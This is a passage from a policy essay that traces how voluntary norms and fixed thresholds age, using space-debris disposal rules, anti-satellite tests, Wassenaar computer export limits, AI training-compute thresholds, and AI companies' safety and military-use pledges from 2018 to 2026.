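| Over 1,000 kg | 37% | 4% | 15% | 43% |

Nearly all of the smallest satellites comply with the guideline, with almost no effort from their operators. Constellations dominate the 100–1,000 kg group, where half the satellites came down sooner than the guideline required. The heaviest satellites, which can produce the most fragments, comply least.

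Satellites that start out too high are a better test of the norm, because their operators have to use fuel to comply. Over the past decade, operators brought between 5% and 85% of these satellites within the limit each year, and the share has been rising. Success rates were higher for rocket bodies, the used upper stages that carry satellites into orbit, at 45% to 90%. A rocket stage finishes its job within hours, often with a working engine and some fuel left, whereas a satellite may have to make its last manoeuvre after ten years of wear. The share of rocket bodies that re-enter the atmosphere under control rose from 10% to over 65% in a decade.

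ESA infers all this from tracking data, without asking the owners. Its estimates of how long an object will stay in orbit depend on forecasts of solar activity, so the figures shift a little from one edition to the next.

Much of the compliance fits the warning from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that parties often comply because an agreement requires little of them. But the guideline may also have influenced where operators put their satellites. Darren McKnight of the tracking company LeoLabs told the FCC that the 25-year limit encouraged operators to choose orbits below 650 km, where they could comply without doing anything. If so, some of the "natural" compliance was deliberate. It also contributed to crowding at those altitudes.

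### Fifty satellites and five thousand

The drafters of the 25-year limit had in mind satellites launched one at a time or in small groups. Suppose a company operates 50 satellites, replaces each after five years, and loses control of one in ten before bringing it down. It then replaces ten satellites a year and leaves one of the old ones in orbit. If each dead satellite takes 25 years to fall, the company will eventually have 25 of them in orbit at any time.

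A company with 5,000 satellites and the same failure rate strands 100 a year and ends up with 2,500. In general,

*D* = *N* · *f* · *T* / *L*

where *D* is the number of dead satellites in orbit, *N* the size of the constellation, *f* the failure rate, *T* the years a dead satellite stays up and *L* the working life of each satellite. The risk of collision grows faster than *D*, because any two objects whose paths cross can collide. Twenty-five dead satellites make 300 possible pairs, and 2,500 make about 3.1 million.

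The large company would have to cut its failure rate from 10% to 0.1% to leave no more dead satellites than the small one. Even if it met the IADC's goal of 99% success, it would leave 250 dead satellites.

The guideline also permits a lot of debris even when nothing fails. If the large company switched off every satellite after five years and let each drift for another 25, it would still comply with 25,000 dead satellites in orbit, five times its number of working satellites. With a five-year limit, it would have 5,000. Real constellation operators do much better than this, but the 25-year limit does not require them to.

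The FCC first asked publicly in November 2018 whether the benchmark was still relevant, and SpaceX launched its first large batch of Starlink satellites six months later. The benchmark thus became obsolete about sixteen years after the IADC adopted it. By the end of 2021, more than 4,800 satellites were operating, many of them less than two years old. In a letter defending its new debris rules, the FCC reported pending applications for over 64,000 more.

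### From 25 voluntary years to five binding ones

On 29 September 2022 the FCC voted to require satellites that will fall from low orbit on their own to do so as soon as practicable, and no later than five years after their missions end. The vote came just under twenty years after the IADC adopted its guidelines. Under the rule, a mission ends when the satellite can no longer maneuver to avoid collisions or, if it never had that ability, when it finishes its main job. The rule also covers foreign satellites whose operators want to serve American customers.

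The strongest evidence against the change came from NASA, whose debris office had calculated that a five-year limit would reduce debris by only 10% over 200 years. The office called this "not a statistically significant benefit". McKnight replied that the simulation missed much of the harm at lower altitudes, where fragments fall within decades but threaten working satellites in the meantime. Operators also have to use fuel to avoid old satellites that nobody can steer. The two arguments concern different harms, and the FCC was right to count both. NASA's estimate is still a reason to doubt that the five-year limit will solve the long-term debris problem.

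NIH and the ISSCR loosened their rules when these hindered research that scientists wanted to do. The FCC could tighten its rule partly because satellite companies suffer from one another's debris, and most of the companies that commented supported a five-year limit. Some could also easily meet it. SpaceX told the FCC that 25 years was far longer than most current missions needed, and its own satellites fly low enough to fall out of orbit quickly. Some companies wanted a shorter limit for large constellations, and the FCC left open the possibility of one year.

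The FCC exempted satellites already in orbit and gave companies two years to adjust, so the limit applies to satellites launched after 29 September 2024. The rule took effect that August through a notice in the Federal Register (2024). The FCC refused a request from Amazon's satellite business for an automatic exception for satellites that break down, but it allows operators to apply for waivers and treats scientific missions as a special category.

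The FCC can withhold a licence or fine a company, which the IADC cannot do. In October 2023 it announced its first penalty for space debris, $150,000 against Dish Network for leaving an old television satellite well short of its agreed disposal orbit. That case concerned a much higher orbit and an earlier promise in Dish's licence, so the five-year limit has not yet been tested in a comparable case. The first satellites covered by the limit reached orbit only in late 2024, and few will reach the deadline before the 2030s.

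In July 2026 the FCC overhauled its satellite licensing. Applicants will mostly certify that they meet the debris requirements, and those that cannot must give further evidence or seek a waiver. Applicants can also obtain a conditional licence before submitting a debris plan, but they may not launch until the FCC has approved one, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The changes speed up licensing and keep the debris review, but the FCC will depend more on companies' own assurances.

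The rule does not cover American government satellites, foreign satellites that do not serve the American market, or rocket stages, which the FCC does not license. According to *Space Debris Regulations* (2026), from the trade blog SpaceNexus, the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses launches, has withdrawn its proposed disposal rule for upper stages and will decide case by case. The 25-year guideline is still the main international standard for much of the world's traffic.

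ESA adopted a stricter standard for its own projects in 2023. A spacecraft must leave low orbit in under five years, and its total chance of hitting anything larger than a centimetre before it re-enters must be below one in a thousand. The second condition should stay effective for longer than a fixed time limit. As an orbit fills up, the same satellite faces a higher risk of collision, so the operator has to bring it down sooner even if nobody amends the standard. ESA also requires a 95% chance of successful disposal, instead of the usual 90%, for satellites in low orbits that would take more than 25 years to decay, according to its *SDM compliance evolution*. ESA warns in its annual report that disposal success rates everywhere will soon need to approach 100%.

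### Four tests and their debris

Under the IADC's guidelines, states should also avoid destroying satellites on purpose. If they must, they should do it low enough for the fragments to fall quickly. Four states have since each destroyed one of their own satellites with a direct-ascent weapon, a missile fired from the Earth's surface.

| Test | Approximate altitude | Trackable debris |
|---|---|---|
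| China, January 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 pieces, most still in orbit |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | About 170 pieces, none left |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | About 130 pieces, none left |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | At least 1,500 pieces, most now gone |

The clause on deliberate destruction lasted four years and three months before its first serious breach, by China, whose space agency had joined the consensus of October 2002. The American and Indian tests arguably fell within the exception for low altitudes. The United States also said it shot down its failing spy satellite to keep toxic fuel from reaching Earth, although the shot showed that a missile-defence interceptor could hit a satellite.

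The UN's guidelines of December 2007 contain much the same clause, which held for almost fourteen years, until Russia's test. The debris endangered Russia's own cosmonauts on the International Space Station and the crew of China's station, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. Russia admitted the test but denied that the fragments posed a threat, so it disputed how the norm applied rather than rejecting the norm. American commanders initially expected the debris to stay in orbit for years and perhaps decades, but much of it came down sooner. ESA (2025) reported that the resulting surge in re-entries peaked in 2022.

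The debris from China's test is clearing much more slowly. The Secure World Foundation, an American research group, counts the debris from every anti-satellite test since the 1960s. Its *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) put the number of tracked pieces still in orbit at 2,920, and its *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) put it at 2,773, about 5% lower.

### The American pledge and the UN vote

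On 18 April 2022, five months after Russia's test, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. It did not give up the missiles or promise not to use them in war. The pledge required little change because it made explicit a policy the United States had followed since 2008, as SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) points out.

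That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. India abstained, and Russia and China voted against. The two had long wanted a treaty against weapons in space instead, and they objected that the resolution left states free to build and use anti-satellite missiles. The objection is accurate, but it does not explain why either country would need to create more debris.

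By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the commitment, including every member of the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Payload's *Industry Backs International ASAT Ban* reported that 26 firms from nine countries, including launch companies and constellation operators, had signed a statement in favour.

Of the 37 states that made the commitment, only the United States had ever destroyed a satellite in this way. The other three states that had done so did not join. Most of the remaining signatories had neither the weapon nor a plan to build one, so their promises are as untested as the 14-day limit on embryo research was before 2016.

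### Restraint or lack of need?

By December 2026, the American pledge had lasted four years and seven months with no known breach. The Secure World Foundation's count of all debris ever tracked from anti-satellite tests rose by only 53 pieces between its 2025 and 2026 reports, far fewer than another test like Russia's would have produced. The latest report covers only the period up to the end of February 2026, but a later test would have been difficult to hide because the US military and several private companies track debris and publish what they find.

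However, five years without a test is weak evidence of restraint. There were four tests in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021. If tests happened at random at that rate, about a quarter of five-year periods would have none (e^(−4/3) ≈ 0.26). There were also no tests for eleven years between 2008 and 2019, when no country had made such a pledge.

China, Russia and India have not made the pledge, but they too have conducted no destructive tests since 2021, so the pledge cannot be the main reason for the pause. The more likely reason is that a destructive test now offers little. All four states have shown that their missiles work, and they can keep practising by aiming at an empty point in space, as China and Russia have done. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* reaches a similar judgement about the tests'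 value.

Armed forces can also interfere with satellites in other ways. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) describes large-scale jamming and false navigation signals, along with Chinese satellites that practise close approaches to other objects. According to the Secure World Foundation, militaries are using only non-destructive methods in current wars. Jamming leaves no debris and a government can stop it at will, so a military has good reasons to prefer it whatever its government has promised.

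Whether countries needed destructive tests explains only part of their behavior. Russia had tested its missile several times without hitting a satellite, and in 2021 it destroyed one anyway, perhaps as a signal to the United States. Concern about debris, and about the reaction to it, probably also influenced how countries tested. The United States and India destroyed satellites at altitudes from which the debris would soon fall. After the outcry over its 2007 test, China kept developing its missiles without destroying another satellite. This apparent restraint began before the pledge and owed more to a shared interest in usable orbits than to the pledge itself. China now has a space station and growing constellations to protect.

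A new weapon would put the pause under more strain. The Secure World Foundation cites reports that China may have a new interceptor, and its military might want to prove that it works. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that the US Space Force was racing to deploy weapons to match those of China and Russia. Even if states keep the pledge, it could fail to prevent debris because it covers only one method of destroying satellites. A weapon that enters orbit and then rams its target would create the same fragments as a missile from the ground, but testing one would not break the pledge. The older IADC clause covers deliberate destruction by any method, but two states have already broken it.

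## Computer performance thresholds in export controls

Limits on the speed of exported computers have gone out of date in a year or two, because computers improve much faster than satellites. The 25-year limit on how long dead satellites can stay in orbit took about sixteen years to go out of date. Governments have been raising the computer limits since the early 1990s, so there is a long record of how fixed limits hold up as technology advances.

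### A voluntary list that national laws enforce

During the Cold War, Western governments agreed through a committee called CoCom on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc, and members could block one another's sales. CoCom closed in 1994. The 33 members of its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, approved the founding document by consensus in July 1996. The arrangement now has 42 members, including the United States and Russia but not China.

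The members keep a shared list of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses). They amend it by consensus, normally at one plenary meeting a year. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that the arrangement is voluntary and each government licenses exports under its own law. A member that refuses to sell a listed item reports the refusal, but another member may still make the sale. The list is a non-binding norm for governments, but companies must follow it once a government copies it into law.

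Export limits on computers predate the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 1991 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to put special safeguards on machines above 195 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second). The early American limits below applied to exports to countries such as Russia and China, while the Wassenaar limits applied to the members' shared list.

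| Agreed or announced | Limit | Whose limit |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops | US and Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | US and Japan |
| January 1996 | 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | US |
| July 1999 | 12,300 Mtops civilian, 6,500 military | US |
| August 2000 | 28,000 Mtops | US |
| January 2001 | 85,000 Mtops | US |
| January 2002 | 190,000 Mtops | US |
| December 2002 | 190,000 Mtops, up from 28,000 | Wassenaar (US rule December 2003) |
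| December 2005 | 0.75 WT | Wassenaar (US rule April 2006) |
| December 2009 | 1.5 WT | Wassenaar (US rule June 2011) |
| December 2011 | 3 WT | Wassenaar (US rule July 2012) |
| December 2013 | 8 WT | Wassenaar (US rule August 2014) |
| December 2015 | 12.5 WT | Wassenaar (US rule September 2016) |
| December 2016 | 16 WT | Wassenaar (US rule August 2017) |
| December 2017 | 29 WT | Wassenaar (US rule October 2018) |
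| December 2021 | 70 WT | Wassenaar (US rule February 2023) |

WT stands for weighted teraflops, the unit the United States adopted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). A computer's WT is the number of 64-bit additions and multiplications it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by 0.9 for the vector processors found in traditional supercomputers and by 0.3 for ordinary processors. A machine with ordinary processors therefore reaches 0.75 WT at 2.5 trillion calculations a second.

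The US limit rose almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002, doubling about every 13 months. The Wassenaar limit in the new unit doubled about every 29 months. The Wassenaar limit was already slower to rise than the US limit before the unit changed. In March 2002, the Federal Register (2002) still gave 28,000 Mtops as the multilaterally agreed level, while the United States was letting companies ship machines almost seven times that fast to China without an individual licence.

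National procedures added further delay. The United States took between four and eighteen months to adopt each Wassenaar change in the table, with the longest delay following the December 2009 plenary. A 1998 law required the president to send Congress a report justifying such changes, and the report on this change went to Congress only in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

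### The 1995 test for a useful limit

The first limit was soon outdated. In February 1993, twenty months after the agreement with Japan, Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics, where an employee pressed him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study that the Clinton administration commissioned, describes the exchange and finds that officials tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up.

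A proposed test for setting the performance limit has a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the performance of the best machine that governments cannot realistically control, because manufacturers sell it in large numbers through many dealers or because the countries of concern can build it themselves. A limit below that level burdens exporters without keeping such machines from those countries. The upper bound is the computing power needed for the military uses that governments want to prevent. The limit has to be below that level, or exporters can freely sell machines powerful enough for those uses. If the lower bound rises above the upper one, no useful limit exists.

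In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000–5,000 Mtops. They found a group of weapons research uses starting at about 7,000 Mtops and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting, at about 10,000. This left a narrow range in which to set a limit. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, so they advised officials to redo the analysis at least once a year.

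The upper bound can also fall. Once engineers have solved a problem, better software lets them solve it again on a weaker computer. The designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 Mtops. Mass-produced processors far surpassed that level within a few years.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, was unconvinced by the lower bound. Its *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) objected that the Stanford study gave no empirical evidence that machines of 4,000–5,000 Mtops were beyond control. American companies' subsidiaries dominated sales abroad and had to obey American rules, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. GAO had a point, since what governments can control depends partly on how much they are willing to spend on enforcement. Officials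 didn't follow the study consistently either, and could not explain to GAO why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 Mtops, well inside the range that the study had classed as uncontrollable.

Controls on single machines had some effect, because a laboratory that has to smuggle its computers, and risks losing them, is at some disadvantage even if it gets them. In 1998, IBM's East European subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegal exports and paid a fine of $8.5 million after 17 computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Russia later agreed to move the computers to a civilian centre.

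### Clusters of ordinary machines

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that share one large calculation over a network. Its builder can buy each part legally, because no single part exceeds the limit. The Stanford study mostly left clusters out and recommended further work on them.

By May 1999, a technical committee advising the US Commerce Department had reported that clusters built from readily available parts reached about 70,000 Mtops. The government nevertheless set its limit for countries such as China and Russia at 28,000 Mtops in August 2000. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) concluded that controls on individual machines could not keep this much computing power from anyone, and included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India.

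Running a cluster was harder than building one. Scientists at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move the data by hand. Clusters also suited some problems better than others. Even so, a useful limit was hard to set. McLoughlin and Fergusson list the computing power that various military tasks required, including 10,457–21,125 Mtops for simulating a nuclear blast and 46,000–76,000 for three-dimensional modelling of nuclear weapons. Clusters could match most of that by 1999. The most demanding task on the list needed more than 120,000 Mtops, so the American limit of 190,000 in 2002 was above the minimum for every task listed.

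The American officials who raised the thresholds had evidence mainly that fast computers were easier to get. They had little evidence that the danger had fallen, unlike NIH when it relaxed its recombinant DNA rules. In 2000 GAO criticised them for not examining what military uses each increase would permit. The threshold was reportedly raised to 190,000 Mtops in 2002 because that was the rating of a popular server design with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

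GAO, the Defense Science Board and the think tank CSIS recommended abandoning Mtops in 2000 and 2001. Clinton said in January 2001 that he would support ending the controls on computers altogether, but the 1998 law prevented this, and in 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing it. A new unit replaced Mtops almost three years later. It fit newer processors better but still measured machines one at a time.

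### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose the best freely available machine has performance *P* today and performance doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it is *P* · 2^(*t*/*d*). A limit set at *k* times today's level is crossed when 2^(*t*/*d*) = *k*, which gives

*t* = *d* · log₂(*k*)

If the limit is five times today's level and performance doubles every 12 months, *t* is about 28 months. Doubling the limit adds only one doubling period, in this case 12 months, however high the limit already is. To make a limit last ten years at that pace, a drafter would have to set it at about a thousand times today's level, and it would restrict nothing for most of the decade.

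The limit of 7,000 Mtops that took effect in January 1996 was about 1.56 times the lower bound of mid-1995, taking 4,500 as the midpoint. The Stanford forecast of 16,000 by the end of 1999 implies a doubling about every 30 months. At that rate, the formula gives 19 months, so ordinary machines would have crossed the limit around January 1997, a year after it took effect. The government didn't announce the next increase until July 1999, two and a half years later. Counting clusters shortens the limit's life to only weeks, because growth from 4,500 Mtops in mid-1995 to 70,000 in May 1999 is a doubling every 12 months. This second estimate is rough because the 1995 figure largely excluded clusters.

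The 28,000 limit was obsolete more than two years before the government adopted it in August 2000. Clusters had reached 2.5 times that level by May 1999 and, assuming the same growth rate, had passed it around the start of 1998.

### Training-compute thresholds for AI

When governments began to regulate AI, they again set thresholds based on computation. The new thresholds are based on the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model, rather than the speed of a machine. They are legal rules set in laws and executive orders, not voluntary norms, but the numbers become outdated in the same way.

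President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, the largest known model at the time, had used about 2 × 10²⁵, so the threshold was five times that amount. Epoch AI has estimated that training compute for leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year, doubling about every five and a half months. By the formula, a model would reach the threshold after 13 months, in late November 2024. The first model that Epoch AI judged to have exceeded it, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order for political reasons four weeks earlier, just before the threshold would have applied.

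A limit on exported computers fails once ordinary machines exceed it, whereas a reporting threshold for AI models starts working when the first model exceeds it. The threshold becomes obsolete later, when it covers many models that nobody considers dangerous or misses some dangerous ones. The European Union chose 10²⁵ operations for its AI Act, half of what GPT-4 had used, and kept the figure when duties for the largest models began in August 2025. By then, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. The European Commission can change the number without new legislation. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, uses 10²⁶ and requires officials to reconsider its definitions every year from 2027.

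These thresholds can also miss capable models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with leading American ones but was trained with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European figure. Goodman and colleagues described the same effect in 1995, when better software reduced the computing power needed for a given military task. Some AI companies tie safeguards to tests of what a model can do rather than to compute, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework.

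One American rule included a version of the Stanford lower bound. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, controlled exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted closed models weaker than the best model whose weights anyone could download, so the threshold for control would have risen automatically as open models improved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

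The limits on AI chips have had to change often. Wassenaar's unit counts 64-bit calculations, but AI developers mostly train models using numbers with fewer bits, so in October 2022 the United States set separate limits based on both a chip's computing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Within weeks, Nvidia was selling a version for China with the same computing speed but slower connections. The United States rewrote the limits a year later. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* recommends regular updates and a standing technical advisory process, much as the Stanford study did thirty years ago.

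### Controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added hacking tools to the list, largely because European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. They defined "intrusion software" as software that evades detection or defeats a computer's defences to take data or run outside instructions. The list controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

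Defensive researchers need much of the same technology. To show a company that its product has a flaw, a researcher often writes code that exploits the flaw and sends that code abroad with an explanation. When the United States proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw, test a client's network or help a foreign colleague during an attack. Waiting for a licence could leave victims exposed. The US government withdrew the proposal and returned to the Wassenaar group to renegotiate.

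Members could not agree on a full correction in 2016. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents, and narrowed the control on software to tools for commanding and controlling an intrusion. The United States adopted the revised controls in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision. The original wording covered the wrong people from the start because it described a technique that attackers and defenders share, whereas the computer limits went out of date. The standing body corrected the wording only after a large member had refused to carry it out.

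### Russia's veto and the lists outside Wassenaar

Any member of Wassenaar, including Russia, can block a change, and most other members have been trying to keep advanced technology from Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the list, although members could still make small updates. Russia has also obstructed new members, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

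Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could still agree on some changes to their export controls at the December 2025 plenary. *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that they clarified entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. It announces no new controls on advanced chips or quantum computers.

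Governments that wanted controls on quantum computers or chipmaking equipment adopted them outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands, Japan and others added such items to their national lists, often in nearly identical words. In September 2024 the United States did the same and waived its licence requirement for some exports to countries with equivalent controls. The waiver gave allies a reason to match the American list, an incentive Wassenaar had never offered.

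The European Union followed in 2025. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, citing the Financial Times, describes this as the first time since the invasion that the European Commission had updated the EU list without international consensus. The Commission argued that one EU list was fairer to companies than differing national lists. It updated the list again in September 2026, adding some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

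American and European officials have also discussed continuing without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". WorldECR (2024) reports a CSIS analysis that also blames the arrangement's slowness on its unanimity rule and single annual plenary. Those two problems predate the war, as the gap between the American and Wassenaar limits in 2002 shows, so expelling Russia would remove only the most determined opponent. The unanimity rule also protects existing entries, because deleting one requires every member's agreement, including Russia's. Governments therefore have reason to keep the old list while they write new controls elsewhere.

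## AI pledges made to governments and to the public, 2018 to 2026

The Wassenaar limits used fixed numbers to decide which computers were powerful enough to control. In July 2023 seven AI companies made promises to the White House that instead compared each new model with the best existing ones. Companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and to President Trump in September 2026. Most of these pledges are worded so loosely that it is hard to tell when a company has broken them. The pledges that most clearly ended were public promises about military work, which Google and OpenAI withdrew as governments became eager customers.

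### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to have staff and outside experts test systems before release, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They would also label AI-generated content, publish what their systems could and could not do, study harms to society such as discrimination, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

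The July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier" (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day a company released its next model. If it meant July 2023, the promises would soon cover almost every new model from a large company. If it meant the release date, they would cover only a model that overtook all its rivals, and would not apply to a company that stayed slightly behind.

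Eight more companies signed in September 2023, among them Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. Several might never have built a model stronger than GPT-4, so the July wording could have left them with no duties. The White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. This test moves with each company's products, so it cannot go out of date as the computer limits did. But it exempts a company's second-best model, even one far stronger than anything available in 2023. It also exempts a model that is no more powerful overall but is better at a particular task, such as finding software flaws.

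The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. President Biden's order on AI covered some of those issues until Trump revoked it, and Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody rescinded the companies' promises when the order was revoked. The promises may still be in force, except where state or European laws have replaced them, though the administration that obtained them has left office. Swaine's term "zombie pacts" may fit them.

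### What companies had disclosed by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They took 30 passages from the eight promises and turned each into a yes-or-no question. The promise to study harms to society, for example, became four questions, such as whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company got a point only if its own public documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed it had done what the passage described. The researchers did not use leaks, journalism or outside analysis.

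The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier tended to score higher.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, or about eight of a possible 48 points, and 11 of them scored zero. Some of the 11 largely do not build their own models, so the promise barely applied to them. Others may have had good security but not disclosed it, since describing defences in detail can help thieves. Only one of the eight promises required companies to report anything to the public.

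The study therefore measured disclosure more than conduct, and only at a single date, so a company that scored 60% could have been improving or getting worse. Detecting decay would require applying the same 30 questions every year. A high score also does not establish that the pledge changed anything, because many of these companies already tested their models and offered rewards for reporting flaws. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as fulfilment, fit each company's role, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

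### The Seoul deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. If a company could not do this for a model, it promised not to develop or deploy it. Four more companies joined later, and the 20 signatories included American, European, Chinese, Korean and Emirati companies.

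These commitments had a deadline and relied on triggers tied to model capabilities. Anyone could also check whether a company had published a framework. By March 2025, the evaluation group METR had counted twelve companies with published policies. Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu were among the eight without one. xAI had published only a draft, which it promised to finish within three months but did not finish until August.

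If the pledge's central requirement was to publish on time, several signatories broke the pledge nine months after making it. The pledge still had some effect. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their first frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, and the timing is hard to explain without the deadline. However, companies chose their own thresholds and could rewrite them later, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done.

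Later summits did not check whether companies had kept their earlier pledges. The Paris declaration, which the United States and Britain declined to sign, focused on wider access to AI and on AI's effects on work and the environment. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made new voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Neither summit imposed consequences on the companies that had missed the Seoul deadline. The host and theme change with each summit, so the series is a poor substitute for a standing body.

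The best-known accusation of a breach concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the early version experimental and said it was keeping its promises. Both the White House and the Seoul texts called for public reporting, but neither set a number of days, so the dispute was about application in Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's sense. A three-week delay is weak evidence of a serious breach, though millions of people could use the model during that time.

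### Google's and OpenAI's limits on military work

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

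Google removed the list of forbidden uses on 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after publishing it. In a post on the new principles, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. What counted as a weapon was as clear in 2025 as in 2018, so the old wording had not become obsolete. But military demand had grown, and Google's competitors were meeting it.

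Staff pressure had also weakened. In 2018 employees effectively enforced the norm before Google wrote it down, but in April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of workers over sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses, part of its usage policy of March 2023, ended sooner. The company deleted those words on 10 January 2024, less than ten months later, and kept a narrower rule against using its products to harm people or develop weapons. It said it wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency. That December it announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

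Both cases count as formal weakening. Better technology contributed, since armed forces had little use for the language models of 2018 and many uses for those of 2024. The rules remained as precise as before, but the companies were more tempted to drop them as a result. Neither company had promised anyone in particular to keep its ban, so each could change it by editing a web page.

A company can lose business by keeping such a limit. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. The government, which has often made voluntary norms last in other fields, was in this case the customer that most wanted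 an exception.

### Government access under the June 2026 order

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to arrange early government access to the most powerful models. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On 4 August the White House presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it.

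The administration decided not to publish the framework's text. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, assembled the main terms from news reports and people familiar with the process. A developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to finished as possible. Officials keep it in a high-security setting, where even the developer's staff may have limited access. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but it defines neither term clearly. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests for that decision may be classified.

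The framework appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models that most worry the US government, though a voluntary American arrangement would have had little influence on their makers anyway. Smaller developers fear that customers will come to prefer closed models because the government has examined them.

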